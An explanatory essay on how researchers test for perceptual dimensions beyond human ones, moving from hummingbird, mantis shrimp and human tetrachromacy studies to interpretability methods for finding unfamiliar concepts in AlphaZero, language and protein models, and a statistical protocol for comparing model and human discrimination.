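Birds choosing between identical lights should score 0.5. At least part of the excess in a score of 0.58 probably comes from the statistics rather than a leaked cue, because the model assumes that birds are never worse than random at choosing the rewarded colour. Suppose someone tosses a hundred fair coins twenty times each and estimates each coin's chance of heads, but rules out values below one half in advance. Coins that happen to land heads more often get estimates above one half, while the others can't get estimates below it, so the average is too high even though every coin is fair.

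A faint real cue, such as a whiff of sugar, would also raise the score, and we cannot tell from 0.58 which explanation is right. But the same cue would have been present in the colour experiments, so the sensible comparison for 0.83 is 0.58, not the theoretical 0.5.

The birds distinguished ultraviolet+red from both ultraviolet and red, and ultraviolet+green from both ultraviolet and green. They also told apart mixtures of the same two colours in different proportions. The team compared ultraviolet+yellow only with plain yellow. Scores for colours along the ultraviolet+green line rose as the two lights moved further apart in the standard geometrical model of bird colour vision, but scores for ultraviolet+red showed no clear trend. Pairs of colours that are equally far apart in the model may therefore not be equally easy for the birds to tell apart.

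A bird could distinguish some of these pairs using only one type of cone. For example, it could tell green from ultraviolet+green with its ultraviolet cones alone, because only one of the lights contains ultraviolet. A dimension of colour requires the nervous system to compare cone types. The most useful pair for testing this was a mixture of 33% ultraviolet and 44% green against one of 59% ultraviolet and 27% green.

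These percentages are shares of the total stimulation of the bird's cones, so the green share can fall while the green cones' response stays the same. If that response is 44 units for both lights, the total rises from 100 units to about 163, and the ultraviolet cones' response rises from 33 to about 96. The team estimated that the green cones responded almost equally to the two mixtures, so the birds could not have used those cones alone to tell the mixtures apart.

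However, the ultraviolet cones responded differently to the two lights, so the birds could in principle have relied on those cones alone. Stoddard and colleagues doubt this because they suspect, partly from earlier work on another hummingbird species, that the birds do not tell pure ultraviolet lights apart by intensity. They consider it "highly plausible" that the birds compare the two cone types. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment directly excludes only one of the two single-cone explanations.

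They are similarly careful about the number of dimensions, and write that the results suggest but do not prove that hummingbirds are tetrachromats. As the worked example with three wavelength bands shows, a visual system with too few receptor types confuses two lights only when their difference lies entirely in its null space. Most pairs of lights also differ in other ways, so three well-placed receptor types could perhaps separate all 13 pairs.

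A colour-mixing experiment like Daumer's with bees would provide stronger evidence. Researchers would have to show that four primaries can match any light the birds see, including broad mixtures such as white, and that three cannot. Christa Neumeyer obtained such evidence for goldfish in 1992, but researchers have rarely attempted the experiment with birds. The experiment is slow because each match is a failure to discriminate, which takes many visits to establish.

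The scores are also averages over a population. The team estimated that 281 hummingbirds used the area in 2017 and 198 in 2018, but did not know how many took part in each experiment. An average well above the null shows that at least some individuals can discriminate the colours, but not how much individuals differ.

### Twelve receptor types in the mantis shrimp

Counting an animal's receptor types can mislead about how many perceptual dimensions it has, although it is much easier than running thousands of behavioural trials. The count gives the right answer for honeybees but a badly misleading one for mantis shrimps, a group of marine crustaceans. Some mantis shrimp species have 12 receptor types for colour, each sensitive to a narrow band between the deep ultraviolet and the far red.

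Thoen and colleagues (2014), in *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp*, tested how finely the animals could discriminate wavelengths. They trained four to seven mantis shrimp to recognise ten colours, then offered each familiar colour beside another that differed by 5 to 100 nanometres (Popular Science, *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*). Wang and Marshall compare the results with those for other animals, and give each result as a range because the smallest difference an animal can discriminate varies across the spectrum.

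| Animal | Receptor types for colour | Smallest difference discriminated (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 1–8 |
| Goldfish | 4 | 3–20 |
| Honeybee | 3 | 5–20 |
| Mantis shrimp | 12 | 15–25 |

How finely an animal discriminates colours doesn't show how many dimensions its colour vision has. A person with very precise colour vision is still a trichromat, and an animal could have many dimensions and be imprecise along all of them. The mantis shrimp's poor discrimination was surprising because an animal that compared neighbouring receptors in the usual way, by subtracting one signal from another, should have done much better. Thoen and colleagues ruled out this kind of comparison and suggested that a mantis shrimp identifies a colour from the pattern of receptors that respond, much as a scanner reads a barcode.

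Later experiments complicated this proposal. If mantis shrimps used only the barcode method, they should have trouble with pale colours, which stimulate all 12 receptor types in much the same pattern as grey does. An earlier study had found that a larger species, the peacock mantis shrimp, could not tell a pale blue container from grey ones. But *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (Streets, England and Marshall, 2022) found that the species Thoen had used could distinguish pale red, orange, green and blue from grey. The animals were even better with pale red and pale blue than with stronger versions of those colours.

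Wang and Marshall then repeated the grey-card experiment under coloured light. They hid food in the heads of plastic cable ties and trained each animal to take a coloured tie presented with two grey ones. For the tests, they covered the tank with a coloured filter and used ties that had never touched food, so the animals could not choose by smell. Under a green filter, a grey tie reflects green light and stimulates many of the same receptors as a green tie, so an animal needs to compare receptor signals to tell them apart.

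Mantis shrimps trained on green scored 71% in daylight and 76% under green light, and those trained on red scored 75% and 74%. Guessing would give 33%. Wang and Marshall call this the first direct behavioural evidence that mantis shrimps compare receptor signals, which they probably do alongside some version of the barcode method.

The scores of animals trained on blue fell from 76% to 40% under blue light, which was not reliably better than guessing. But this group had only four animals, and calculations suggested that blue and grey ties contrasted very little in that light. The researchers had also excluded any animal that scored below 50% in daylight, and only 20 of the 69 that began training remained. The exclusions are sensible, because bad choices by an animal that has forgotten the task or is about to moult are not evidence about its eyes. Even a well-trained animal may fail for reasons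 largely unrelated to its normal vision. Streets and colleagues found that their animals got worse at telling colours from grey the longer they spent under artificial light, probably because their eyes began making different pigments.

It is still unclear how many dimensions mantis shrimp colour vision has. One clue is the number of wavelengths at which discrimination peaks. Animals with two to four interacting receptor types typically have one fewer peak than receptor types. Thoen's data show four peaks between 400 and 750 nanometres, a range that eight of the mantis shrimp's receptor types cover. Wang and Marshall point out that the peaks line up with four rows in the animal's eye, each containing two of these receptor types. Each row may therefore work as a separate two-receptor system.

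### Women with a fourth cone type

People provide a cleaner example because they can follow instructions and researchers can read their genes. About 6% of men have a mild colour deficiency called anomalous trichromacy, in which the spectral sensitivity of one cone type is closer than usual to that of another. The gene is on the X chromosome, and each cone cell uses only one X chromosome, so a woman who carries the gene on one of her two has both the ordinary cones and the shifted type. About 12% of women are carriers and so have four types of cone.

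*The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (Jordan, Deeb and colleagues, 2010) tested whether carriers see a fourth dimension of colour. In the main test, each woman saw three brief flashes. Two were pure orange, and the other was a mixture of red and green that can look exactly the same to a person with normal colour vision. She had to say which flash was different.

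The team varied the ratio of red to green and the brightness of the orange across 90 combinations, so that every normal observer would encounter a match somewhere in the set. They controlled for stray cues as carefully as researchers who test animals do. Flickering noise hid the edges of the coloured disc, where the lens of the eye might separate the wavelengths, and white noise in the women's headphones covered the sound of the shutters.

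Nearly all the carriers made errors in the same region as people with three cone types. Only one, cDa29, made no errors at any ratio. She was faster than everyone else and did equally well when retested two months later. The paper's abstract describes her as one of 24 carriers of the more common form of the condition, but only 18 of those women took the flash test. Seven carriers of the rarer form also took it, and none of them behaved as a tetrachromat.

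A second test used painted discs from two sets of pigments. The researchers had calculated that some discs from different sets would match for normal observers but look different to men with the more common form of the condition. Participants rated how different every pair looked, and a computer mapped the discs so that the distances between them fitted the ratings. The maps for four of nine carriers, including cDa29, needed an additional dimension to separate the two sets, and none of the maps for the 16 controls did. But the other three of those four women had failed the flash test in the usual way, and the researchers say that a stricter statistical correction would leave fewer than four carriers with the additional dimension. The flash test deserves more weight, because a participant can't pass it by having unusual opinions about similarity.

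Pigments alone did not explain the result either. The shifted cones of cDa29 peaked about 12 nanometres from the nearest ordinary type, a large separation. But another carrier with a separation of 11 nanometres showed nothing unusual on either test, while one with only 4 nanometres was among the four whose results needed the extra dimension on the map. The relative numbers of each cone type and the way the brain uses their signals probably matter too. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* suggests that in most carriers the cortex never develops the wiring to compare the extra cones' signals separately.

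An extra cone type sometimes adds a dimension of colour vision. In most New World monkeys, males have two cone types, but about two thirds of females inherit a third and can use it to see an additional dimension of colour. Researchers also gave mice an extra cone pigment, and some of the mice could use it. The receptors alone therefore don't show whether an animal sees the extra dimension, so researchers have to test its behaviour.

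Jordan's experiment also shows that whether people can tell two stimuli apart depends on which people are tested. Six of the ten sons with anomalous vision could distinguish painted discs that looked alike to ordinary observers, even though doctors classify the sons' colour vision as deficient. Researchers who claim to have found a dimension humans lack therefore need to report which humans they tested.

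### What a positive result leaves open

When an animal passes a well-controlled discrimination test, the information must have reached its nervous system in a form that can guide a choice, even if scientists are wrong about the mechanism. Stoddard and colleagues assumed that their broad-tailed hummingbirds have an ultraviolet-sensitive cone, as almost all birds active by day do. But a genetic analysis of another hummingbird species had failed to find the gene for the cone's usual pigment. If broad-tailed hummingbirds lack the gene too, their choices still show that they detect ultraviolet, but they must do so in some other way. Colour vision can depend on more than pigments. One butterfly distinguishes shades of red with a single red-sensitive pigment, because coloured filters in its eye change the sensitivity of some receptors.

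Passing the test also does not show that an animal uses the dimension in ordinary life. The hummingbirds learned about ultraviolet+green because the researchers put sugar beside it. To find out whether such colours might matter outside the experiment, Stoddard and colleagues analysed 965 feather colours and 2,350 plant colours. They calculated that about 30% of the feather colours and 35% of the plant colours would be nonspectral for a hummingbird, compared with 7% and 19% for a person. The birds therefore have many chances to use these colours, but the survey does not show that they choose flowers or mates by them. To test that, researchers would need to change the colour of a real flower or feather and observe how the birds respond.

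Finding out what the animal experiences is harder still. In 1889 an anonymous critic of Lubbock's book doubted that we could conclude animals see or hear merely because their sense organs direct their movements, and Kelber and colleagues report that such doubts persist. Stoddard and colleagues wonder whether a bird sees ultraviolet+green as a blend of two colours, like the two notes in a violinist's chord, or as an entirely new colour. Their experiment can't settle this, because the birds would have visited the same feeders either way.

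## Finding candidate dimensions inside a model

The researchers who tested hummingbirds knew which colours to try, because physicists can measure ultraviolet light and most birds have a cone type that responds to it. Researchers who study a language model or a chess program rarely have such a clue. They need a candidate dimension before they can run a discrimination test, and if the dimension matches no human concept, they have no name to start from. Barez and colleagues write that finding concepts that matter to a model but do not fit human categories "remains underexplored".

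Some researchers have nevertheless tried to find candidate dimensions. One team compared a chess program's games with human games, and another looked for known concepts whose relations do not make sense. Several have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and could collect the features that no label fits.

### Why a probe finds only what its labels contain

A probe needs labelled examples, so it cannot find a concept that nobody has thought of. Even with a familiar concept, it can miss a difference between the model's version and the human one. Suppose a researcher labels chess positions by whether White controls the centre, but the model tracks control of the centre only while both queens are on the board. The probe will still find a direction that separates most of the positions correctly, and its mistakes will look like noise. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model's concept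 has the same boundaries as the label.

Pierucci and colleagues list other methods that start from human categories. Network Dissection compares the units of a vision network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, textures and colours. Persona vectors start from a written description of a personality trait. Pierucci and colleagues compare the results of such methods to Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has seen signs of extraterrestrials. Networks could represent an enormous range of things, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones, perhaps because they built their tools to find those.

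AlphaZero is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath and colleagues showed in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. They also broke the activations into factors without using labels, and people could interpret several of these factors. A network can evidently arrive at human concepts on its own, but testing for those concepts doesn't measure how much else it represents.

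### Searching AlphaZero's lines of play

In a 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues described a search for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero. In the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that a direction in the network's activations can represent it.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible moves and replies. For any position, the search chooses one line of play and rejects many others. The team assumed that a plan has a reason behind it, so some property of the positions should consistently distinguish the chosen line from the rejected ones.

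To find that property, they look for a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a rejected line. The constraint says that the weighted sum must be at least as high on the chosen line at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. (Weights that are all zero satisfy the inequality as printed, so a working version has to demand some margin between the two lines.)

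Suppose a layer has three activations, and the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, 0) after the first move and by (2, 0, 1) after the second. The weights (0, 1, 1) and (½, 0, 0) both give the chosen line an advantage of 1 after each move. The total size of the weights is 2 for the first set and ½ for the second, so the optimisation picks the second set, which uses a single activation.

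Many solutions can fit a single pair of lines, so the team added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also checked that the optimisation could recover concepts they already had labels for.

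The team went through AlphaZero's games and kept positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Elo is the standard rating scale in chess, and a gap of 75 means the stronger player should score about 61% of the points in their games. Both versions should know what AlphaZero learned early in training, so their disagreements should reflect things it learned late. But people may already know some of what AlphaZero learned late.

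In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing.

The same concept vector fits a position in which a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They compared the vector with those for named concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which give some idea of the concept but do not define it.

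### Choosing layers by rank

To decide which layers to search, the team took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They ran AlphaZero's network on both sets and stacked the activations from each set into a matrix, with one row per position. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span.

| Layer | Rank, grandmaster games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
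|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the human games, a difference of about 5%. So at least 412 directions in AlphaZero's games lie outside the span of the human games, and possibly more, since the human games may span some directions that AlphaZero's do not. The team searched layers 19 and 23, where the difference was largest.

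Schut and colleagues informally treat rank as a proxy for the number of concepts. The proxy is rough because a direction adds one to the rank however little the activations vary along it. A single concept can also occupy several directions, and the directions for different concepts can overlap.

The team argues that more varied positions can't explain the difference, because the ranks at the input are almost equal. But the input mostly records where each piece stands, and its rank doesn't measure how the pieces combine. Two sets of games could have the same input rank even if one contained many more unusual arrangements. Comparing two separate samples of grandmaster games would be a useful null control, because it would show how much the rank varies when both sources are human.

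### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The optimisation produced many vectors that represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. To remove them, the team first tested whether a student model could learn each concept. They collected "prototypes", positions in which AlphaZero's plan satisfied the concept's constraints. The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

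Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that trained on prototypes improved more on new examples of the concept. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations. But they also improved more than the control students on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from the prototypes being good chess lessons in general.

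The team then scored the remaining concepts for novelty. A standard technique called singular value decomposition turns each matrix of activations into an ordered list of perpendicular directions, known as basis vectors. The researchers reconstructed each concept vector as closely as possible from the first k basis vectors for human games, then from the first k for AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with the human basis − error with AlphaZero's basis

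If the human basis left an error of 0.40 and AlphaZero's left 0.25, the novelty score would be 0.15. Both bases use the same number of vectors, k, so AlphaZero's can't have a lower error just because it contains more. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 passed both.

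### What the novelty score measures

The "human" basis comes from AlphaZero's own activations on positions from human games, not from measurements of people. A positive score therefore means that AlphaZero's games represent the concept's direction better than recorded human games do, not that the concept is beyond human understanding.

What appears in grandmasters' games can differ from what grandmasters understand, so the filter can err in two ways. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a real game, and the idea would then score as novel. AlphaZero may also represent something in grandmasters' positions that no grandmaster has noticed. The human basis would include the direction for it, so the filter might discard the kind of concept the team wanted.

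The comparison may also favour AlphaZero's basis, because the team extracted the concept vectors from AlphaZero's games. A fairer test would extract vectors from human games in the same way and check how often they pass.

Requiring concepts to be teachable makes sense for a project that aims to teach people, and grandmasters did improve after studying the puzzles. The requirement is less suited to finding dimensions that humans lack, because the concepts that are hardest to learn might be the best candidates. The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same kind of network, so a concept it learns easily may still be hard for a person.

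Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, because a complex idea may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece. The bishop puzzle seems to combine familiar ideas (provoking a weakness, retreating and giving up material) in an unfamiliar way. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the discoveries as "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans", but the novelty score is not enough evidence to call them machine-specific.

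### Chess with shuffled pieces

A concept that AlphaZero uses only in standard openings might be a memorised pattern. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with known concepts in another chess model, which has 270 million parameters and chooses moves without searching ahead. The model plays at grandmaster level in ordinary chess but is much weaker at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are useless.

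The team used 1,500 standard positions to train probes for six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. Experts then labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. One of the three kinds of probe, a sparse vector similar to the one in the AlphaZero search, detected knight outposts with 83.6% accuracy in standard positions and 72.4% in Chess960. For control of the centre, its accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 72.9%. Across all concepts and probes, accuracy fell by about 1 to 12 percentage points. The average fall was 8 points, which is less than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract.

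Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the probes may also have learned features of standard positions and failed when those features disappeared. Training and testing on Chess960 alone should have solved that problem, but it gave even lower accuracy for several concepts, perhaps because 240 positions are too few to train a good probe.

Accuracy also fell from as high as 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18, which the team describes as a drift towards "alien representations". The probes recover less information about the six concepts from later layers, but this does not show that an unfamiliar concept has replaced them. The network might discard information no longer needed to choose a move, or encode it in a form that these probes miss.

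The study used a different model and concepts that people already knew, so it does not directly test the AlphaZero discoveries. But it suggests that researchers who find a candidate dimension in ordinary chess should test whether it still activates consistently when the pieces start in different positions.

### Concepts that cannot be reconciled

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for a missing concept through its effect on familiar ones. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who descends towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both. Someone with no concept of depth could not make sense of this, and their confusion would be evidence of the missing concept.

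To find such cases, the team trains three smaller networks on the model's activations. The first, a concept bottleneck model, estimates a set of known concepts and solves a task using only those estimates. The second, a "black-box" network, solves the same task but can use any information in the activations. The third is an SAE. Each known concept and each SAE feature corresponds to a direction, and the team measures how similar any two directions are on a scale from −1 to 1.

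Two known concepts and an SAE feature are "frustrated" if the similarity between the concepts has the opposite sign from the product of their similarities with the feature. For example, suppose the concepts are the two polar distances and the feature is depth. The distances have a similarity of −0.5 with each other, and similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 with depth. The product of the last two is +0.2, which suggests that the distances rise and fall together, even though their similarity with each other is negative. Measuring height instead of depth would not remove the frustration, because it would reverse the sign of both similarities with the feature and leave their product unchanged.

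The size of the product, here 0.2, measures the frustration. For each pair of known concepts, the team takes the SAE feature that gives the largest value. Frustration is a sign that the relation between two known concepts depends on something else. It is not a logical contradiction, because two arrows 100 degrees apart can both be within 50 degrees of a third.

Many SAE features are irrelevant to the task, so ordinary angles between directions can mislead. The team instead gives more weight to directions in which a small change in activations would alter the black-box network's answer. A single input provides only one such direction, along which any two concepts either fully agree or fully oppose each other, so frustration is impossible. The team therefore averages over many inputs on which the network is nearly undecided.

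They first tested the measure on a simulated treasure hunt, with depth as the unknown concept. They ran 50 simulations on a round Earth and 50 on a flat one, where depth has no effect on surface distances. Frustration was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054), but ordinary angles did not reliably distinguish the two (p = 0.118).

Next they generated 600 artificial datasets. Bottleneck models were less accurate when the unknown concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them or was unrelated (p < 0.0001). The black-box networks did about equally well with conflicting and reinforcing concepts (p = 0.13), so the conflict had not made the task itself harder. The team also proved that, for data of this kind, the best possible accuracy using only the known concepts is

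½ + (1/π) arctan √(S/N)

where S is the useful signal available through the known concepts and N is the signal that they cannot capture, plus noise. When S and N are equal, the best accuracy is 75%. An unknown concept that conflicts with the known ones can reduce S. One that is unrelated to them only increases N, which costs accuracy without causing any frustration.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. The first was recognising sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts. These oppose each other, but both increase with sentiment intensity, the third concept, which the team withheld. The second was telling gulls from terns in photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern withheld. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts was higher when the third was missing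 than when the bottleneck model learned all three.

The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The match is less surprising because each test compared only ten pairs of results, which limits the possible p-values. The ten results came from overlapping training data, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent experiments would be.

In every experiment, the "unknown" concept was one that the researchers knew and had left out. They also chose the real examples because the three concepts had the right pattern of correlations. The method can reveal that a list of concepts is incomplete, but nobody has yet used it to find a concept that people lacked. To look for one, researchers could compute frustration with every relevant concept they can name, then examine the SAE features that still cause it.

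### Features that no label fits

The simplest route is to train an SAE, label every feature that matches a known concept and examine the rest. This can leave a very large number of features, not all of which are candidate dimensions. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins and reasons about what they do. The researchers compared its SAE features with annotations of 100,000 proteins in the Swiss-Prot database. The annotations covered 562 concepts for individual residues, the building blocks of a protein, and 8,714 for whole proteins. The match rate was 13.7%, compared with 1.1% for an untrained SAE, so about 86% of the features were left over.

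Some of these features may correspond to things biologists understand but have not recorded in the database. *RumiFold* counts a missing annotation as evidence against a label, so 13.7% is a lower bound. Its SAEs also did not have a dedicated feature for every known concept. One the team trained on the activations of another protein model, ESM-C, had a dedicated feature for only 37 of 179 concepts describing domains, repeats and motifs, and 17 of 141 describing binding sites. Each missing concept may be spread across several features, none of which matches the label well enough on its own. *DECODE* (2026) calls this feature splitting.

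Comparing features with more kinds of annotations could further reduce the number left unexplained. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) investigates whether features in a small protein model correspond to local geometric structure. A feature that matches no biological function might correspond to a particular bend in the protein chain.

If the standard for a label is loose enough, every feature gets one. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE with 16,384 features, all with detailed biological descriptions written by GPT-5 agents. This SAE is different from those in *RumiFold*, so the figures are not directly comparable. But much of the gap between 14% and 100% probably comes from different definitions of a label. A database match has to pass a statistical rule, while a language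 model can write a description of almost anything.

A better rule is to count a feature as labelled only if its description predicts when the feature will activate. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. A second model writes a description of the feature from passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict activations on other passages. If the predictions fail, the feature may have no simple meaning, or the second model may have written a bad description. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by trying several labelling models and giving them more varied passages. Pierucci and colleagues consider a feature a promising candidate if its labels keep changing while its activations and effects stay the same.

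Tools for browsing features can hide the remainder again. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) mapped 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2. GPT-5 mini described each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most, and the map placed features with similar descriptions together. Isolated points were supposed to reveal rare concepts, and one of them was a feature for dashes and list markers.

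Because the map uses only the descriptions, a feature with a bad description ends up in the wrong place. One description covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and that feature was filed under programming, glyphs and emojis. The feature may be incoherent, or it may follow a pattern that the description misses. To find more cases like this, researchers could look for descriptions that list unrelated examples or predict activations poorly, rather than for isolated points on the map.

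Selecting features by what activates them can also miss relevant candidates. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token predictions changed. Few features had one consistent effect, and some with clear descriptions had weak or unexpected effects. A feature with an ordinary label may therefore have an effect that its label does not suggest, and a search limited to unlabelled features would miss it.

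Finally, a leftover feature may come from the SAE rather than the model, because the same activations can be broken into concepts in more than one way (*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, 2026).

### What each route can miss

| Route | Dimensions it can miss | False candidates it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for known concepts | Any that nobody has labelled | None directly, though low accuracy can look like evidence of an alien concept |
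| AlphaZero search | Those that also appear in human games, are hard to teach or have no linear representation | Ideas that people understand but seldom play |
| Concept frustration | Those that are unrelated to the known concepts or reinforce them | Familiar concepts missing from the list |
| Unlabelled SAE features | Those split across several features or hidden by a plausible label | Unrecorded or split familiar concepts, and artefacts of the SAE |

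The methods miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. A concept that is unrelated to every known one causes no frustration, but an SAE may still give it its own feature. Researchers might notice an SAE feature with a plausible but wrong label because it causes frustration between two other concepts.

The AlphaZero search is the hardest to transfer to language models. AlphaZero learned without human games, so the team could compare its play with a separate record of human play. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so researchers have no similarly separate record to compare them with. The method for choosing positions transfers more easily, because researchers can compare two saved versions of any model and study the inputs where their outputs differ.

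All four routes use labels, annotated databases or old games as their record of what humans know. People can easily recognise some concepts that are missing from all of these records, so researchers also have to show people the inputs and test whether they can tell them apart.

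## Testing whether a model separates inputs that people cannot

The discrimination test that biologists use on bees and hummingbirds carries over to models, with one large change. A biologist who studies ultraviolet vision can take human failure for granted, because the physiology of the human eye explains it. Researchers have no comparable account of everything people can notice in a photograph or a page of text, so they have to test people as carefully as they test the model. The procedure has five steps:

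1. Build pairs of inputs that differ along the candidate dimension and match in everything else people could use.
2. Train people on examples with feedback, then test them on new pairs until the data show that their accuracy is close to chance.
3. Run the model on the same new pairs, and count how often the candidate feature is stronger for the correct member of the pair.
4. Repeat both tests on null pairs, which go through the same preparation but do not differ along the candidate dimension.
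5. Search for other differences between the members of each pair, remove them and test again.

The third step requires a count because a difference in activations means little by itself. A network usually computes without the random noise of a nervous system, so changing one pixel or comma will nearly always change some activation slightly. The feature should shift in the same direction on pairs that weren't used to find it, and do so more reliably than on null pairs.

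### An invented example

Suppose a language model has an SAE feature that no label fits. A researcher suspects that it activates when neighboring words have similar lengths. She writes two versions of each of several passages by swapping synonyms and changing the word order. Long words cluster together in version A and alternate with short ones in version B. The two versions have the same meaning, number of words and average word length.

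Twenty readers practise on 100 pairs. After each guess, the experimenter tells them which version was A, but she never explains the rule. Each reader then judges ten new pairs, and together they get 104 of 200 right. In the same 200 pairs, the model's feature is stronger for version A 184 times, or 92%. As a null control, she writes 200 pairs in which both versions alternate long and short words, and tosses a coin to decide which version to call "A". The feature is stronger for the "A" version in 103 of these pairs, close to the 100 expected if nothing separates them.

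She then finds that token count could explain the result. The model receives text as tokens, and rare words often split into several. Her clustered versions happened to need rarer synonyms, so they averaged 130 tokens against 121 for the others. When she rewrites the pairs to equalise the token counts, the feature picks out version A only 117 times in 200. Most of the original effect came from token count, and rhythm may explain the small remainder.

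Her null control could not have revealed this, because a null control detects only cues that are still present in the null pairs, and her null pairs did not differ in token count. The hummingbird control with two identical lights had the same limit. It could reveal a cue from the smell of sugar, but not one from a difference in brightness that accompanied the difference in colour.

The model did separate passages that the readers could not, since readers do not see tokens. But the researcher would have been wrong about what it was responding to. If the effect had instead survived, and readers could sort the passages once she explained the rule, the feature would be an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas rather than something people cannot perceive.

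### What 104 out of 200 shows about people

The readers scored 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 59%. That result is consistent with guessing, but also with being able to pick the right passage 57% of the time, so it does not show that the readers lack the ability.

To show that people are close to chance, the researcher needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, she chooses a range of accuracies around 50%, such as 45% to 55%, that she will treat as negligibly different from chance. The range needs a lower limit because readers who are reliably wrong can also tell the passages apart. She can claim equivalence at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the range. The method uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, one against each limit, at 5% each.

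A score of 104 out of 200 gives a 90% interval from 46% to 58%, so the test fails. If the readers are guessing, the test needs about 860 trials to have an 80% chance of passing. A score of 507 out of 1,000 would pass, with an interval from 48% to 53%.

How tightly an experiment must bound human accuracy depends on the claim. If the model scores 92%, showing that people score below 55% is enough to establish that they are far worse at the task. No finite experiment can establish that human accuracy is exactly 50%, so the claim that people have no sensitivity at all needs a much narrower bound, and halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

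These calculations assume independent trials, but people differ in ability. The total would also be 104 if nineteen readers got five out of ten and one reader got nine. That reader might have a real ability, like that of the woman known as cDa29, who seemed to see a fourth dimension of colour. Or she might have been lucky, since the chance that at least one of twenty people gets nine or more right by guessing is about one in five. The researcher should invite her back for more trials, and should report individual scores as well as the average.

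The researcher should also include some easy pairs. A reader who fails those has probably stopped paying attention, so that reader's score on the hard pairs is not good evidence of whether people can tell them apart.

### Cues the experimenter cannot perceive

The token counts in the example have a close parallel in research on bees. Experimenters often punish a bee's wrong choice with quinine, a bitter solution that looks exactly like water to people. But quinine absorbs ultraviolet light, so bees may see a faint tint in it. A bee could then appear to have learned a difficult visual task when it was only avoiding the tinted drops. *Through an animal's eye* (Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues, 2024) found 22 recent papers on visual learning in bees that used quinine as a punishment, none of which mentioned the problem.

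Nobody knows whether the tint affected the results. In earlier control experiments, bees did not learn to avoid targets marked only by a drop of quinine, but the background may also have absorbed ultraviolet and hidden the tint. Four of the 22 papers describe tubes or drilled holes that probably kept the solution out of sight. Only two report both the ultraviolet in the lighting and the ultraviolet reflected by the surface under the drops. For the other 16, readers cannot work out what the bees could see.

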